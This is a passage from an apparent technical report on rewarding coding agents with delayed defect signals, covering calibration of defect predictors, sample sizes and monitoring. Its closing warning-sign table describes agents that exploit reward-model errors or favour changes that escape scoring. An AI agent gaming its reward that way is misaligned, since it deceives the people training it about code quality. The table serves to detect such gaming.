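Shahini, Bartel and Pohl (2025), in *On the calibration of Just-in-time Defect Prediction*, tested three defect predictors on commits from OpenStack, where 13% were labeled defective, and Qt, where 8% were. They also tried two ways of rescaling the predicted probabilities. The table gives the expected calibration error on the test commits.

| Predictor | Project | Original | Platt scaling | Temperature scaling |
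|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepJIT (neural network) | OpenStack | 35% | 2% | 36% |
| DeepJIT | Qt | 33% | 2% | 34% |
| CodeBERT4JIT (pretrained code model) | OpenStack | 12% | 4% | 6% |
| CodeBERT4JIT | Qt | 8% | 2% | 4% |
| LApredict (logistic regression on lines added) | OpenStack | 9% | 8% | 9% |
| LApredict | Qt | 3% | 3% | 2% |

*Platt scaling* replaces the model's raw output q with αq + β before converting it to a probability, and fits α and β on separate data. *Temperature scaling* only divides q by a constant. This moves predictions toward or away from 50% but cannot lower all of them, which is probably why it did not help DeepJIT, whose probabilities were mostly too high.

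Platt scaling pushed the predicted probabilities of a defect below 50%, so a classifier with the usual 50% cutoff would rarely label a commit defective. This matters less for a reward, which uses the probability itself.

A predictor can have a low calibration error without being useful. On Qt, LApredict had a calibration error of 3% but caught only 2.4% of the defective commits. A model that predicts the average defect rate for every change would be perfectly calibrated, but an agent could learn nothing from it, so the trainer also needs the Brier score and AUC.

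Rescaling also depends on the accuracy of the labels it is fitted to. If the trainer fits it to the labels available at day 30, the average prediction moves to 5.7%, however good the original model was. The trainer should instead fit it to older changes that have mature labels and were not used for training. Shahini and colleagues did not compare early labels with later ones, so their figures do not measure the error caused by censoring.

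### How many changes the comparison needs

Comparing two agent versions by their flags takes a lot of data. Schoenfeld's formula, as given in *Empirical comparison of win ratio and joint frailty models* (2025), is

D = (z₁ + z₂)² / [r(1 − r) · (log HR)²]

Here D is the total number of flags required, and r is the share of changes from one version. For a test at the 5% level with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference), z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84. With equal groups and a hazard ratio of 0.8, D is 7.85 / (0.25 × 0.0498), or about 630. If 3% of changes are flagged during follow-up, the test needs about 21,000 merged changes.

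| Hazard ratio | Flags needed | Merged changes, if 3% are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66 | 2,200 |
| 0.7 | 247 | 8,200 |
| 0.8 | 631 | 21,000 |
| 0.9 | 2,829 | 94,000 |

If the new version made only a tenth of the changes, detecting a hazard ratio of 0.8 would take about 1,750 flags. The formula also assumes proportional hazards, meaning that the ratio stays constant over time. *An approach to trial design and analysis* (Royston and Parmar, 2014) proposes a joint test that can also detect a ratio that changes. Keeping 80% power with that test would take about 775 flags.

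If each project uses only one version, correlation between outcomes in the same project raises the required sample size further. The sample size must be multiplied by the *design effect*, which *Power and sample size for cluster randomized and stepped wedge trials* (2020) gives as 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of changes per project and ρ is the correlation. With 100 changes per project, a correlation of 0.01 doubles the requirement to about 42,000 changes, and a correlation of 0.05 raises it to 125,000. Randomly assigning tasks to both versions within each project avoids most of this increase.

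Existing studies of agent code are much smaller. In comparisons within 128 repositories, Rahman and colleagues could detect only hazard ratios below 0.63 or above 1.58 for agents other than Devin, even though they counted every modification, not just defects.

A team that merges 50 agent changes per working day would need about 20 months to reach 21,000, and by then it would probably have replaced the agent. A large provider has far more data. *Will It Survive?* reports that AIDev contained 814,522 pull requests from Codex by August 1, 2025, about 11 weeks after Codex was released, or more than 10,000 a day, although maintainers did not merge all of them. A provider is limited mainly by the wait for defects to surface, and also by its restricted access to customers' histories.

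A team that checks the results every week and stops at the first significant difference will get too many false alarms from an ordinary test. *The Anytime-Valid Logrank Test* (2020) describes a test that remains valid under continuous monitoring.

### The experiment that would settle the matter

The truncation test measures how well a method predicts flags, but not whether an agent trained with it writes better code. A correction can cancel out when training compares attempts of the same age, as in the earlier example with four attempts.

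A direct experiment would train two agents from the same starting model, using the same tasks, records and amount of compute. The only difference would be how the reward scores unflagged changes. One agent's reward would count them as correct, and the other's would use a delayed-feedback model. A third agent's reward could use a fixed waiting period, the simplest alternative. Each method needs several training runs, because two runs of the same method can produce different agents.

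The agents would then attempt the same new tasks in copies of the same projects. Inspectors who do not know which agent wrote each change would look for defects and confirm them with tests. This would remove censoring from the comparison because nobody has to wait for users to find the defects.

If 20% of one agent's changes are defective and 16% of the other's, inspecting about 1,450 changes from each would detect the difference with 80% power. If inspectors miss 30% of defects, they would need to inspect about 2,200 from each. Variation between training runs would increase both numbers. The team should also count completed tasks, in case one agent declines more work than the other. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

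### Warning signs in use

Once a reward is in use, the team can track the average reward of a fixed set of changes, including those that people later flag. If the model is correct, this average should stay about the same as the changes age, as it did in the running example.

| Warning sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Average reward falls as the same changes age | The reward ignores hidden defects |
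| Average reward rises as the same changes age | The model assumes that people find defects faster than they do |
| The newest agent always looks best | The reward does not correct for age |
| The newest agent always looks worst | Flagged changes enter the training data before clean ones |
| Rarely run code earns the highest rewards | The model mistakes a lack of detection for quality |
| More records end early or never begin | Training favors changes that escape scoring |
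| Inspectors find more defects than predicted in the highest-rated changes | The agent is exploiting errors in the reward model |

A new agent may really be better than the last one. The team can check this by comparing flags on changes of the same age and inspecting a random sample of changes from each version.
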